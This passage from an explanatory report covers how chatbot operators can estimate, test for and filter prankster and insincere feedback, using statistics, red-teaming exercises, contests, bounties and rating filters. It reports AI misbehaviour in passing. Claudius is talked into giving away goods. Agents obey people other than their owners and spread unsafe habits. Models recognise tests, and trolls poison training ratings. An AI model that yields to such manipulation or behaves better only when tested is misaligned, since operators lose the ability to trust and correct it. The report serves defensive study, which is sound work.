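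No single attacker is worst in every respect. *Security-First AI* warns that a defence that is strong against an attacker with full knowledge may not hold against one who sees only the system's replies. Similarly, a filter that catches an expert's twenty carefully disguised examples may not help when 3,000 silly messages arrive over a weekend. Preparing for that many messages requires some idea of why large numbers of people would take part.

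An operator that prepares for the worst also has no way to decide when its defences are good enough. For any filter on a feedback channel, we can imagine an attacker who could get past it, so the only completely safe policy is to close the channel and lose the honest corrections too. A company that keeps the channel open accepts some risk and has to estimate how likely each kind of attack is, which depends partly on what potential attackers want.

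### Which decisions should depend on motive

An operator can combine the two approaches by adding up the expected loss from each kind of attack:

expected loss = Σ (number of attacks) × (chance of success) × (damage).

Motive is mainly useful for predicting how many attacks will come and when. It is a much weaker guide to how much damage they will do, as the rabies hoax shows.

Suppose a company suffers 1,000 successful pranks a month, which cost $10 each to clean up, and one successful fraud, which costs $50,000. A delay that prevents 90% of the pranks saves $9,000 a month. Checking every correction that mentions a product, if this prevents half the frauds, saves an average of $25,000. A company that thinks only about its commonest attackers would choose the delay and miss the larger saving. One that thinks only about the worst attacker would choose the checks and might never consider the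 delay, which could cost almost nothing to run. (These numbers are invented too, and with cheaper frauds the order would reverse.)

The security expert is right about decisions where one successful attack would be intolerable or very hard to reverse. A dealer should not let a chatbot sign contracts on the assumption that its visitors are only joking. The same applies when an operator decides whether public votes may change a chatbot's medical answers, whether the chatbot can reach customers' private data, and whether to keep a clean copy of the model from before the public used it. In each case the operator should assume that somebody capable and malicious will attack, because a wrong guess about motive could hurt people or cause damage the operator can't repair.

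Motive is a better guide to decisions that an operator can revise quickly. It can help the operator choose how many staff to have on call after a launch, whether users should see the effect of their corrections immediately, and how to talk about a prank in public. Fullpath's claim to have thwarted every attempt may have reassured car dealers, but claims like that also make some hobbyists want to try again. An operator that is wrong about who is attacking can change the rota, the delay on corrections or the press statement, provided it has already limited what the worst attacker could do.

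## Estimating how many contributors are insincere

To work out the expected loss from pranks, an operator has to know roughly how many to expect. That depends on the base rate, the share of all contributors or contributions that are insincere before any filtering. The two shares can differ a lot, since people who like trolling also comment more, as Buckels and colleagues found. If 4% of users are mischievous and each sends five times as many reports as an honest user, they send

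(0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%

of the reports, so an operator should estimate both.

### How a few jokers can outnumber honest reports

Suppose 100,000 people rate a chatbot's answers and can report dangerous ones. (All the numbers here are invented.) If 4% of the raters are mischievous and half of those file a false report, the operator receives 2,000 false reports. If 0.5% of the 96,000 honest raters see a dangerous answer and 80% of those report it, the operator receives 384 genuine reports. Only about 16% of the 2,384 reports are genuine, even though 96% of the raters are honest.

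In general,

genuine share = (1 − m)·d·r / [(1 − m)·d·r + m·f],

where m is the mischievous share of raters, f the chance that a mischievous rater files a false report, d the chance that an honest rater meets a danger, and r the chance that they report it. The table changes only m.

| Mischievous raters | Genuine reports | False reports | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 368 | 4,000 | 8% |
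| 4% | 384 | 2,000 | 16% |
| 2% | 392 | 1,000 | 28% |
| 1% | 396 | 500 | 44% |
| 0.5% | 398 | 250 | 61% |

Reducing the share of mischievous raters from 4% to 2% removes 1,000 false reports, but the remaining false reports still outnumber the genuine ones by more than two to one. Genuine reports become the majority only when fewer than about 0.8% of raters are mischievous.

The same 4,000 jokers do much less damage when the fault is common. If 20% of honest raters got a boring answer and 80% of those complained, the operator would have 15,360 genuine complaints and 2,000 false ones, so about 88% of the complaints would be genuine. An operator can learn a lot about boring answers from a crowd whose reports are nearly useless for counting dangerous ones. The 384 people still met a real danger, so the operator has to check the reports rather than throw them away.

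### Planted questions and impossible answers

In practice, the operator has to estimate the 4%. One way is to plant questions with known answers among the real ones. For example, a rater who compares pairs of replies might get a pair in which one reply puts Paris in Norway. Another way is to include an answer option that no honest person could choose.

Robert Ross and other researchers in Australia asked 1,044 people whether the Canadian armed forces were secretly developing an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. About 10% said that this was probably or definitely true, according to Macquarie University's *An army of giant raccoons takes on the trolls*. Williams (2026) reports in *Conspiracy theories* that 7.2% said the same in a follow-up with 810 New Zealanders.

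The share who fail a planted question isn't the base rate, because some honest people slip and some jokers happen to answer correctly. If b is the base rate, t the chance that an insincere person fails and e the chance that an honest person does, then

share who fail = b·t + (1 − b)·e,

and so

b = (share who fail − e) / (t − e).

Suppose 3% of raters fail the question, and that honest people fail it 1% of the time (e) and insincere people 50% of the time (t). The estimated share of insincere raters is then 0.02/0.49, or about 4%. An operator can estimate e roughly by giving the question to people who have every reason to be careful, such as its own staff, but t is much harder to estimate. At the end of the Australian survey, the researchers asked people whether they had answered randomly or insincerely, and 13% said yes. Stafford's *The Lizardman constant* reports that only 27% of those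 people had endorsed the raccoon claim. If t is 27% instead of 50%, the same 3% failure rate implies that nearly 8% of raters are insincere, and the genuine share of danger reports falls from 16% to about 9%.

Asking people directly whether they were joking catches a mostly different group. In New Zealand, 8.3% admitted to insincere answers and 13.3% either admitted it or endorsed the raccoon claim, but only 2.2% did both. Williams, Marques and colleagues (2026) accept in *Do you really believe that?* that it is uncertain how valid either method is. Someone who admits to lying may still be joking, for example. But removing both groups made a large difference to estimates of rare beliefs. The share who agreed that governments were hiding that 5G phone networks spread coronavirus fell from 6.5% to 2.7%.

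A third method is to show a rater the same two replies again some days later, with left and right swapped, and count how often the preference changes. Someone who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves every time. Honest people also change their minds, so the operator needs to know how often careful raters do. A joker who reliably prefers the worse reply will pass, and only a question with a known answer will catch them.

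The conspiracy surveys contained something similar, since people could agree both that 5G spreads coronavirus and that the virus doesn't exist. Nearly three-quarters of the New Zealanders who agreed with both claims also showed one of the other signs of insincerity. The rest may have been confused, or may distrust anything a government tells them.

### Teenagers who claim to be giants

Surveys of teenagers provide the best-known evidence on mischievous responses. A reviewer of a 2011 study on bullying asked how the researchers knew that all the teenagers who said they were gay really were. One of the researchers, Joseph Robinson-Cimpian, checked the teenagers' other answers. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* reports that 41% of those who said they were transgender had also said they were unusually tall or short.

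Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, applied the idea to 11,829 students aged roughly 14 to 18. He picked ten questions with answers that are rarely true but might amuse a teenager, such as being blind or very tall, and counted how many of these answers each student gave. One such answer doesn't prove that a student was insincere, since some students are blind. About 2% of students gave three or more. The share was 11.7% among those who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, and 1.5% among those who said they were heterosexual.

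In the full sample, more than 25% of transgender students said they often thought about suicide, compared with 1.2% of other students. Removing that 2% brought the figure for transgender students below 1% and shrank the gap between lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning students and heterosexual students by more than two-thirds. So few students belong to these minorities that a few dozen jokers falsely claiming membership make up a large part of the group.

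That is one explanation, but the screening could also have removed honest students who were in serious trouble. Phillips, Felt and colleagues, in *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, raise this objection to a later version of the method, which counted pregnancy, asthma and carrying a gun to school among its warning signs. Other research has linked all three to belonging to a sexual minority, so the screen would remove honest members of the group whose health researchers were trying to measure. They also point out that nobody had asked the students whether they were joking. Some may have misread the questions or got tired. Unless we already believe that the true gap is small, a smaller gap after screening is not evidence that the screen works.

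This is a strong objection, especially to the drop from 25% to below 1%, because studies done in homes and clinics also find worse health among these teenagers. Robinson-Cimpian's results are good evidence that the estimate depends heavily on a few unusual students, but we can't tell from the data how many of those students were lying. An operator who filters out unusual danger reports also risks removing honest ones, because someone whom a chatbot has really harmed will probably report something unusual.

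### Jokers and people who click for money

Some people give false answers because they want to be paid and haven't read the question. In February 2022 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in an opt-in survey, which anyone can sign up for, whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* shows how false answers can make a rare opinion look more common. In another organisation's opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of people it had recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, 3% of that age group agreed.

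Pew thinks most false answers like those of the submarine captains come from people trying to collect rewards with as little effort as possible, rather than from bored 19-year-olds having a laugh. These people may claim to be young or Hispanic because surveys often look for such respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who then ran Pew's methods research, calculates that somebody with five automated accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. The same cheat would earn about $22 on Pew's own panel, where people can't sign themselves up.

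Careless respondents produce different answer patterns from jokers. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed 11,114 opt-in responses from November 2024. Seven percent of respondents answered yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated yes/no questions, and some answered a question about their lives with "Excellent quality". In a question about undocumented immigrants, 43% chose "They should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" when it was listed first, and 34% chose it when it was listed second. Jokers have to read the question to find the funny answer, so the order should affect them less.

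Mercer also planted four impossible claims. Ten percent of people said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920. If most of them had been joking, far more people should have claimed the space station visit, because the railway agency isn't funny. An operator can make the same comparison by planting one dull impossible answer and one amusing one. People who choose both are probably careless, while people who choose only the amusing one are more likely to be joking.

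Paid raters and volunteers also distort different kinds of feedback. A paid rater who approves every reply makes a chatbot look better than it is, but has no particular reason to report a danger. A volunteer who files a false danger report earns nothing by it. Operators should therefore worry more about carelessness among paid raters and mischief among unpaid members of the public.

Even with the same respondents, the estimate depends heavily on the method. Mercer's impossible claims flagged 18% of the sample, and a commercial screening service flagged nearly half. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a list of voters would have removed 64% and made the data worse. Of the people who refused to give their details, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed, so this method would have removed mostly honest people who valued their privacy.

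### Reading a sample by hand

Many chatbot users only talk, so they never answer a planted question. The operator can instead have people label a random sample of messages, drawn before any filtering. Ju, Xu and colleagues did this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), using conversations from the public release of Meta's BlenderBot 3. Paid labellers judged 31% of the human messages poor, meaning off topic, nonsensical, rude or bad in some other way. They judged 42% of these rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all the human messages.

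To test methods for detecting trolls, the researchers had three people label each of 527 messages from 81 conversations and used the majority label. The labellers were paid by the task and may have clicked carelessly, so the researchers also slipped in a conversation whose correct label they knew and discarded all the work of any labeller who got it wrong.

The 13% is useful as history, but it is a share of messages, so it can't be read as the share of BlenderBot 3's users who were trolls. A few talkative users could have written many of the messages counted. Some people also swear at a chatbot because it has given them a stupid answer, and a polite lie about the capital of Norway might pass as a good message.

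A small sample gives a rough answer in any case. If 4% of 500 independent messages are mischievous, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 1.7 percentage points,

so the true share could easily be anywhere from 2.3% to 5.7%. When many of the messages come from the same conversations, the uncertainty is greater still.

### Why no single rate carries over

The 4% in the worked example is a popular guess. In 2013, 4% of Americans polled agreed that shape-shifting reptiles control the world, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named this sort of noise the "Lizardman constant". In *Bush Did North Dakota* (2020), Alexander repeats that it is hard to get a poll result much below 4% for anything, because some people make mistakes or troll. The NZ Herald mentions a 1973 survey in which 4% of people claimed to have taken a drug that didn't exist.

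The name is a bad guide for an operator, because the figures for the raccoon and submarine items ranged from 7% to 24%. Even a direct measure of trolling, such as the 5.6% of Buckels and colleagues' sample who liked trolling best, describes only that sample.

Products differ in the people they attract and in what those people gain from a false answer. Phillips and colleagues suggest that teenagers may give fewer inaccurate answers at home than at school, where their friends are presumably sitting next to them. Similarly, a chatbot in a banking app probably gets fewer false answers than one in a group chat.

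Age is even less reliable, because insincere people lie about it. Mercer warns that the high rates among respondents who claim to be young or Hispanic don't mean that people in those groups are bad at taking surveys. An operator who gave less weight to every account with a recent birth year would penalize honest young people for the actions of people who pretended to be young.

The rate can also change suddenly, as it probably did for the Watsonville car dealer's chatbot once the screenshots spread. Suppose a raid adds 5,000 mischievous raters to the 100,000 in the worked example, and half of them file a false report. That brings the total to 4,500 false reports, while the number of genuine ones stays at 384. The genuine share drops from 16% to about 8%, which an estimate made the week before would not have predicted.

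## Testing a system against pranksters before release

An operator can't count a product's pranksters until the product has users, but testing before release can show what they would be able to do. Testing can also miss things, as when Microsoft stress-tested Tay but overlooked the trick that caused most of the trouble. Professional red-teamers usually look for the most dangerous thing a system will do, so they may never try what a prankster would try for a laugh.

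### Harmless failures that people share

Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024), in *Hacc-Man*, turned red-teaming into an arcade game with six chatbots to defeat. Players try, for example, to make a children's storyteller swear, get a free car from a dealer, or learn a mayor's home address. Suppose a red team scores these three failures for harm, and also asks 20 strangers whether they would forward a screenshot. (The scores are invented.)

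| Failure | Harm, out of 10 | Strangers who would forward it |
|---|---|---|
| The storyteller swears | 1 | 16 |
| The dealer's chatbot offers a free car | 2 | 18 |
| The council's chatbot reveals the mayor's address | 8 | 5 |

A company with time to fix only one fault should fix the leaked address. But if its red team reports only faults that score 5 or more for harm, the company will release the product without knowing about the other two.

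Harmless failures can still affect a company's decisions. Taco Bell began to rethink its drive-through AI even though the system had successfully processed two million orders, according to the BBC. McDonald's had withdrawn its own system the year before, after mistakes that included adding bacon to somebody's ice cream.

Strangers should see the output without any explanation, because a joke that needs one won't spread far. Testers are poor judges of whether a joke will spread, since they know how hard they worked for the result. They should record how many attempts it took and whether a colleague can get the same result by pasting in the same words.

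For a learning system, the operator also needs to know whether a failure lasts. Testers can use the rating buttons, memory and correction forms on a private copy of the system. The operator then retrains the copy on the testers' submissions and asks it the same questions from a new account. Without this step, the test covers only what happens within one conversation.

Some faults also take time to appear. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with AI agents that had lasting memory, email accounts and access to files. Their eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents that passed unsafe habits to each other. An afternoon's test could easily have missed the spread of unsafe habits. But the researchers were experts looking for failures, so their tests are a poor guide to what a bored stranger would try.

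### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked to Claudius on Slack and "immediately tried to get it to misbehave".

Claudius did well if judged only on severe misuse. It refused to fill orders for sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. But employees talked it into handing out discount codes and free goods. One jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

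Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash, but no new defences against manipulation. The number of discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, partly because of better instructions and partly because employees had grown tired of haggling and moved on to other tricks. An operator who looked only at the discounts could mistake the testers' loss of interest for an improvement in the system.

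The company noticed that its employees were testing less and thought the novelty might be wearing off, so it lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine, describes what happened in an article carried by To Vima. Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel. Within days of the paper letting in nearly 70 journalists, it had given away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 they had persuaded it to buy, and was more than $1,000 in debt. The version with an AI manager resisted for a while, then also made everything free.

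One reporter spent hours on a single attempt and sent more than 140 messages. We would expect someone who only wants a quick laugh to give up much sooner, and the reporter may have kept going because colleagues were watching. An operator who gives each tester ten minutes alone with a chatbot would not see this persistence.

We can't tell from the trial how much of the damage was due to the crowd. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its rules as the conversation history grew, and 70 people produced a lot of it. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude, so we can't infer from its losses how a public product would do. And the journalists had a reason to cause chaos, because it would give them a better article. Even so, the testers were more like a real crowd of pranksters than those in most tests, because they were enjoying themselves and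 could see each other's successes.

### Recruiting and instructing testers

Claudius's history suggests recruiting testers in groups, letting each group share a channel, and replacing the groups before they get bored. Some testers should be skilled, but most should be beginners, because most people who join in a prank are.

Open recruitment can supply beginners. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to make a film guide reveal spoilers, a travel adviser produce nonsensical plans and a meal planner give harmful advice, so minor failures counted. The organisers then chose testers for their next exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Selecting high scorers is sensible for finding difficult faults, but an operator who does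 it repeatedly will end up with a team of experts.

The operator's instructions to testers also affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 ways and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Including definitions of harm had the opposite effect, lowering the success rate from 18.7% to 15.1%.

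The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because the original sets of instructions that included them also differed from the rest in other ways. People may also react differently from an AI attacker, which might refuse to help once it reads a definition of the harm. But Feffer and colleagues' main warning, that an exercise can't rule out harms nobody asked the testers to look for, applies to human testers too. An operator worried about pranks should therefore ask testers to try them, perhaps by telling them to get the system to produce something they would want to send to a friend.

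The reward should match that request. Paying testers by the hour may produce dutiful work, and paying them for each success may produce many versions of the same swear word. It is better to pay the most to the first person who finds a joke that strangers would forward, and a smaller amount to anyone who shows that the joke still works after the system is repaired.

Testers who want a reputation also need to be able to tell people what they found. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of programmes that pay outsiders to find biased AI behaviour, lists the main options as full disclosure, delayed or coordinated disclosure, and no disclosure. A permanent ban on disclosure will put off people like Pliny the Prompter, who sat out Anthropic's contest partly over publication. Immediate disclosure lets others use the trick before the operator has fixed the flaw. A reasonable compromise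 is to let testers share finds with each other during the test, and to publish them later under the finders' names. The operator should set the publication date in advance, so that it can't delay publication indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed.

### Paid testers, simulated attackers, contests and bounties

Paid testers are the easiest to direct. An operator can ask them to try every feedback channel, including the dull ones, and can keep the results private. But they may stop at the first result that earns their fee, while a prankster would keep going to find something funnier.

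Simulated attackers are cheaper to run in large numbers. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite hostile prompts in the style of an invented person. The rewritten prompts succeeded against the target models more often than those from a leading automated method without personas, and they were no less varied. The researchers wrote four personas by hand (a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor), but none was a prankster.

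Adding a prankster to the list of personas wouldn't be enough. The prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if another model judged the reply unsafe. A simulated prankster would therefore have started from somebody else's idea of harm and got no credit for persuading a chatbot to offer a free car. It also wouldn't get bored or show off to friends. Deng and colleagues accept that automated personas only approximate real people, and they built a tool for human testers to write their own. In a trial with 11 practitioners, those who wrote a persona in the first person were more reluctant to make the content more harmful, so staff asked to imagine themselves as trolls may hold back more than real trolls would.

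Open contests attract large numbers of real people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents about 1.8 million times in a month, succeeding more than 62,000 times. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. Split equally, the money would have come to about $86 each for an average of 900 attempts. Some people were presumably hoping for a large prize, but many must have enjoyed the contest or wanted a place on its leaderboards. Those motives make them more like pranksters than salaried testers are, although their targets were less typical of pranksters because the organisers chose the 44 scenarios and decided what counted as success.

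A bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the faults they report. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied what happened when Google raised its rewards for security faults in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious. The average number of faults reported each month rose by 37%, though the evidence that higher rewards caused this overall rise is inconclusive. The increase in valuable faults was clearer. Experienced researchers turned to the better-paid targets, and a few very productive newcomers arrived, but the total number of newcomers did not increase.

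Money evidently influences which faults these people look for, so a bounty that pays only for severe faults will draw them away from embarrassing ones. Many companies don't accept reports of embarrassing faults. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no established way to report a fault. Among the policies that mentioned them, only 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% accepted hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. Yet most of the public incidents they examined concerned what AI systems had said or shown. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that some programmes are open only to people the company invites, which excludes unknown pranksters who have found something worth reporting.

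A bounty is most useful after release, when it can run for years. Before release, an operator could use simulated attackers to find and fix the easy faults, then pay testers to check each feedback channel, and finally bring in groups of playful strangers. This order would keep the strangers from spending their enthusiasm on faults that a program could have found quickly.

### Do contests distract attackers or attract them?

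A contest might give people who want a reputation a legitimate way to earn one. It might also teach thousands of strangers to attack AI systems and show them which company to target. None of these studies counts attacks on a live product before and after a contest, so they don't show which effect is larger.

The evidence that contests and bounties redirect people is indirect. Google's higher rewards changed what experienced researchers worked on, but these researchers were already reporting faults legitimately, and Google had raised the pay rather than the public credit. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest between AI systems and people. The organisers expected start-ups to enter for the prestige of a leaderboard place, but none of the nine they invited accepted. One other start-up and three individuals asked to join without a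 targeted invitation. Public rankings may appeal more to individuals than to companies, although four entrants are far too few to establish this.

There is also some evidence that a contest can produce methods that people could use against products that weren't in it. In the contest with 1.8 million attempts, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially if the first model was hard to break. The organisers planned to publish the test cases, with a private leaderboard to limit misuse, but the 2,000 entrants would still remember what they had learned. However, publicity also gets some flaws fixed, as the hobbyists argued.

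An operator could test whether a contest gives pranksters an outlet by running one with more applicants than places and choosing the entrants by lottery. If the entrants later attacked the live product less than the applicants who lost the lottery, the contest would have worked as an outlet. The comparison wouldn't measure how many people heard about the product only because of the contest.

A famous company probably gains from a public testing contest, because pranksters will attack its chatbot anyway. A regional pump supplier whose chatbot is unknown outside the trade would do better to invite testers privately.

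### What ten thousand clean attempts prove

Suppose testers make 10,000 independent attempts on a system and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that fits the result with 95% confidence, the operator sets this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%.

That sounds reassuring, but if people make 100,000 hostile attempts on launch day, a rate of 0.03% produces

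100,000 × 0.0003 = 30 failures.

Thirty is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. But even if only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, there is a 63% chance of at least one success on launch day, and the test would have found nothing about 90% of the time. To lower the upper limit to one expected success, the testers would need to make about 300,000 attempts without a single success.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test by looking at how close each prompt came to succeeding. A model may refuse a prompt 999 times and comply once, so they estimate each prompt's chance of success instead of recording a single pass or fail. They found that the riskiest prompts follow a fairly regular pattern,

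−ln(−ln p) ≈ A + B · ln n,

where p is now the chance of success for the riskiest prompt expected among n prompts. They fit A and B to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line to a larger n. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

Both calculations assume that launch-day prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't learn from each other. Pranksters do learn from each other, as Tay's users did within five minutes. Suppose the first 20,000 attempts on launch day are people's own ideas, with a success rate of 0.03%, which gives six successes. Somebody posts one of them. A quarter of the remaining 80,000 attempts are copies, and the copied trick works half the time:

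| Attempts | Number | Chance of success | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the post | 20,000 | 0.03% | 6 |
| Copies | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Other attempts after the post | 60,000 | 0.03% | 18 |

The total is 10,024 failures instead of 30. The share of copies and their success rate are invented. In a learning system, those 10,000 copies could also add 10,000 similar bad examples to the next round of training.

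Even if the system is made ten times harder to break, so that only 0.003% of original attempts succeed, there is still a 95% chance that at least one in 100,000 will work, and everyone else can then copy it. Somebody may also try a trick that already works on another company's model.

The operator should measure how often a successful trick works for other people and how quickly staff can block it. During the test, one tester could post a working trick in the shared channel without warning the staff. If half of all attempts to copy the trick succeed, blocking it after 1,000 attempts instead of 20,000 reduces the number of failures from 10,000 to 500.

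### Signs that a test was unrepresentative

A test is suspect if the model can easily recognise it, because the model may then behave better than it would with a real prankster. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations, labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real ones.

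Deliberately difficult prompts can also misrepresent everyday behaviour. Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real conversations with older models, then used the results to predict whether various faults would become more or less common after release. For faults whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, this method got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But old conversations are a poor guide to launch day if nobody was trying to embarrass the new product when they were recorded. They also may not reveal very rare faults, and one fault turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. An operator needs both kinds of test, and should not use the failure rate from one to estimate the other.

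The testers' records can also reveal the test's limits. If every failure falls into a category that the instructions named, the testers probably looked nowhere else. If each person made fewer attempts every day, as Anthropic's employees seem to have done, a drop in failures may only mean that they got bored. If nobody repeated anybody else's trick, the test provides no evidence about copying.

The clearest sign of how well the testing worked comes after release, when the operator can check how many of the first hundred embarrassing outputs that users share resemble something the testers found. If the testers found swearing but most of the shared outputs offer free cars, the operator should change whom it recruits and what it asks testers to do before the next release.

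## Filtering dishonest ratings before a model learns from them

Some of the ratings a chatbot receives after release will be false, however well the operator tested it beforehand. Operators can't check millions of ratings by hand, so they use statistical filters to look for people whose ratings don't fit with everyone else's. These filters work well against some pranksters but can make the trained model worse when used against others. They usually remove some honest ratings too.

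### Checking each rating against the rest

In 2022, Ju and colleagues tested an early set of filters on a small classifier that only had to decide whether a sentence was safe or abusive, so their exact figures don't carry over to a modern chatbot. The classifier learned from 200 real sentences labelled by simulated users, who each supplied about ten labels. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls.

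The standard trolls flipped 80% of their labels, marking abusive sentences as safe and safe ones as abusive. "Master trolls" did the same with sentences written to fool a classifier, such as an insult with no rude words. "Lazy trolls" labelled mostly at random, "safe trolls" marked everything safe, and "unsafe trolls" marked everything abusive. "Gaslight trolls" submitted only disguised abuse and marked it safe.

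A filter has to find suspicious labels without knowing the right answers. Ju and colleagues used cross-validation:

1. Split the ratings into several equal parts.
2. Train the classifier on all the parts except one.
3. Use it to predict the labels in the part it has not seen.
4. Repeat until every rating has a prediction from a classifier that did not learn from it.

A rating is suspicious if it disagrees with the classifier's prediction. This test can work even when half the users are trolls who flip 80% of their labels, because 60% of all labels are still correct and the classifier learns the more common pattern.

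The operator can then remove only the suspicious ratings, or remove all ratings from users who have too many suspicious ones. The operator can also combine these methods, removing all ratings from the worst users and only the suspicious ratings from everyone else.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which scores each rating partly on its own merits and partly on the user's record:

score(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(the user's other ratings)

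Here f(x) is the probability that the cross-validated classifier gives to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over that user's other ratings. The operator chooses α, which sets how much the rating itself counts, and a cut-off below which to drop a rating. Suppose both are 0.5. A troll has submitted a rating that looks plausible (f = 0.6) but has a bad record (g = 0.2), while a helper has submitted one that looks doubtful (f = 0.4) but has a good record (g = 0.9):

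troll: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, so the filter drops the rating

helper: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the filter keeps it

Judging each rating alone would do the reverse. That would be a particular waste of the helper's rating, because a model has most to learn from correct labels that it would have got wrong. (Ju and colleagues write that α = 0 amounts to judging each rating alone, but in their formula α = 1 does that.)

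The table shows the classifier's error rate when half the users were trolls of one type. The figures give equal weight to errors on safe sentences and errors on abusive ones.

| Type of troll | No filter | Remove single ratings | Remove whole users | Remove both | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
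| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

With no trolls, the error was 4%. Standard trolls raised it to 31%, and removing both users and individual ratings brought it down to 12%. A filter that removed exactly the false ratings would have reached 8%, which is still worse than 4% because removing ratings leaves the model less data to learn from.

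The filter that achieved 12% caught 83% of the bad ratings, but only 54% of the ratings it removed were bad. In a set of 200 ratings of which trolls had flipped 80, it would remove about 66 bad ratings and 57 good ones, or nearly half of all the good ratings. Filtering was still worthwhile with so many trolls. When every user was a helper, the same filter raised the error from 4% to 5%, so an operator whose users are nearly all honest may do better without it.

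### Why the filters fail against disguised abuse

Gaslight trolls act much like a prankster who coaxes a disguised slur out of a chatbot and then gives it a thumbs-up. Without filtering, they raised the error to 21%. With the filters that use people's records, the error was higher, between 28% and 38%.

The soft score caught only 7% of the gaslight trolls' ratings, and 78% of the ratings it removed were fine. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because nobody in the data had labelled this kind of abuse correctly. The classifier then has little basis for flagging the trolls' labels, and may flag honest ones instead.

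Removing whole users caught 63% of the bad ratings without removing any good ones, yet it produced the highest error of all, 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. An operator therefore can't judge a filter only by how many trolls it catches. The operator should also train a copy of the model on the filtered ratings and test that copy on examples its own staff have labelled.

### What Meta did with real ratings

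*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's plan to use these filters on a public chatbot that would keep improving from its conversations, an approach called continual learning. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as rudeness or ignoring the question. The researchers would collect the ratings, filter them by user, and retrain the model in large batches rather than during conversations. They would then release the new versions along with the data. Retraining in batches gives the operator a chance to find a prank before the model learns from it.

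Shuster and colleagues also checked users' ratings against those of paid labellers, who agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. The other 30% of likes were not necessarily given as jokes, because three people labelled each reply and the researchers counted it as disliked if any one of them disliked it. If each labeller independently had a 10% chance of disliking a good reply, at least one of the three would dislike about 27% of good replies (1 − 0.9³).

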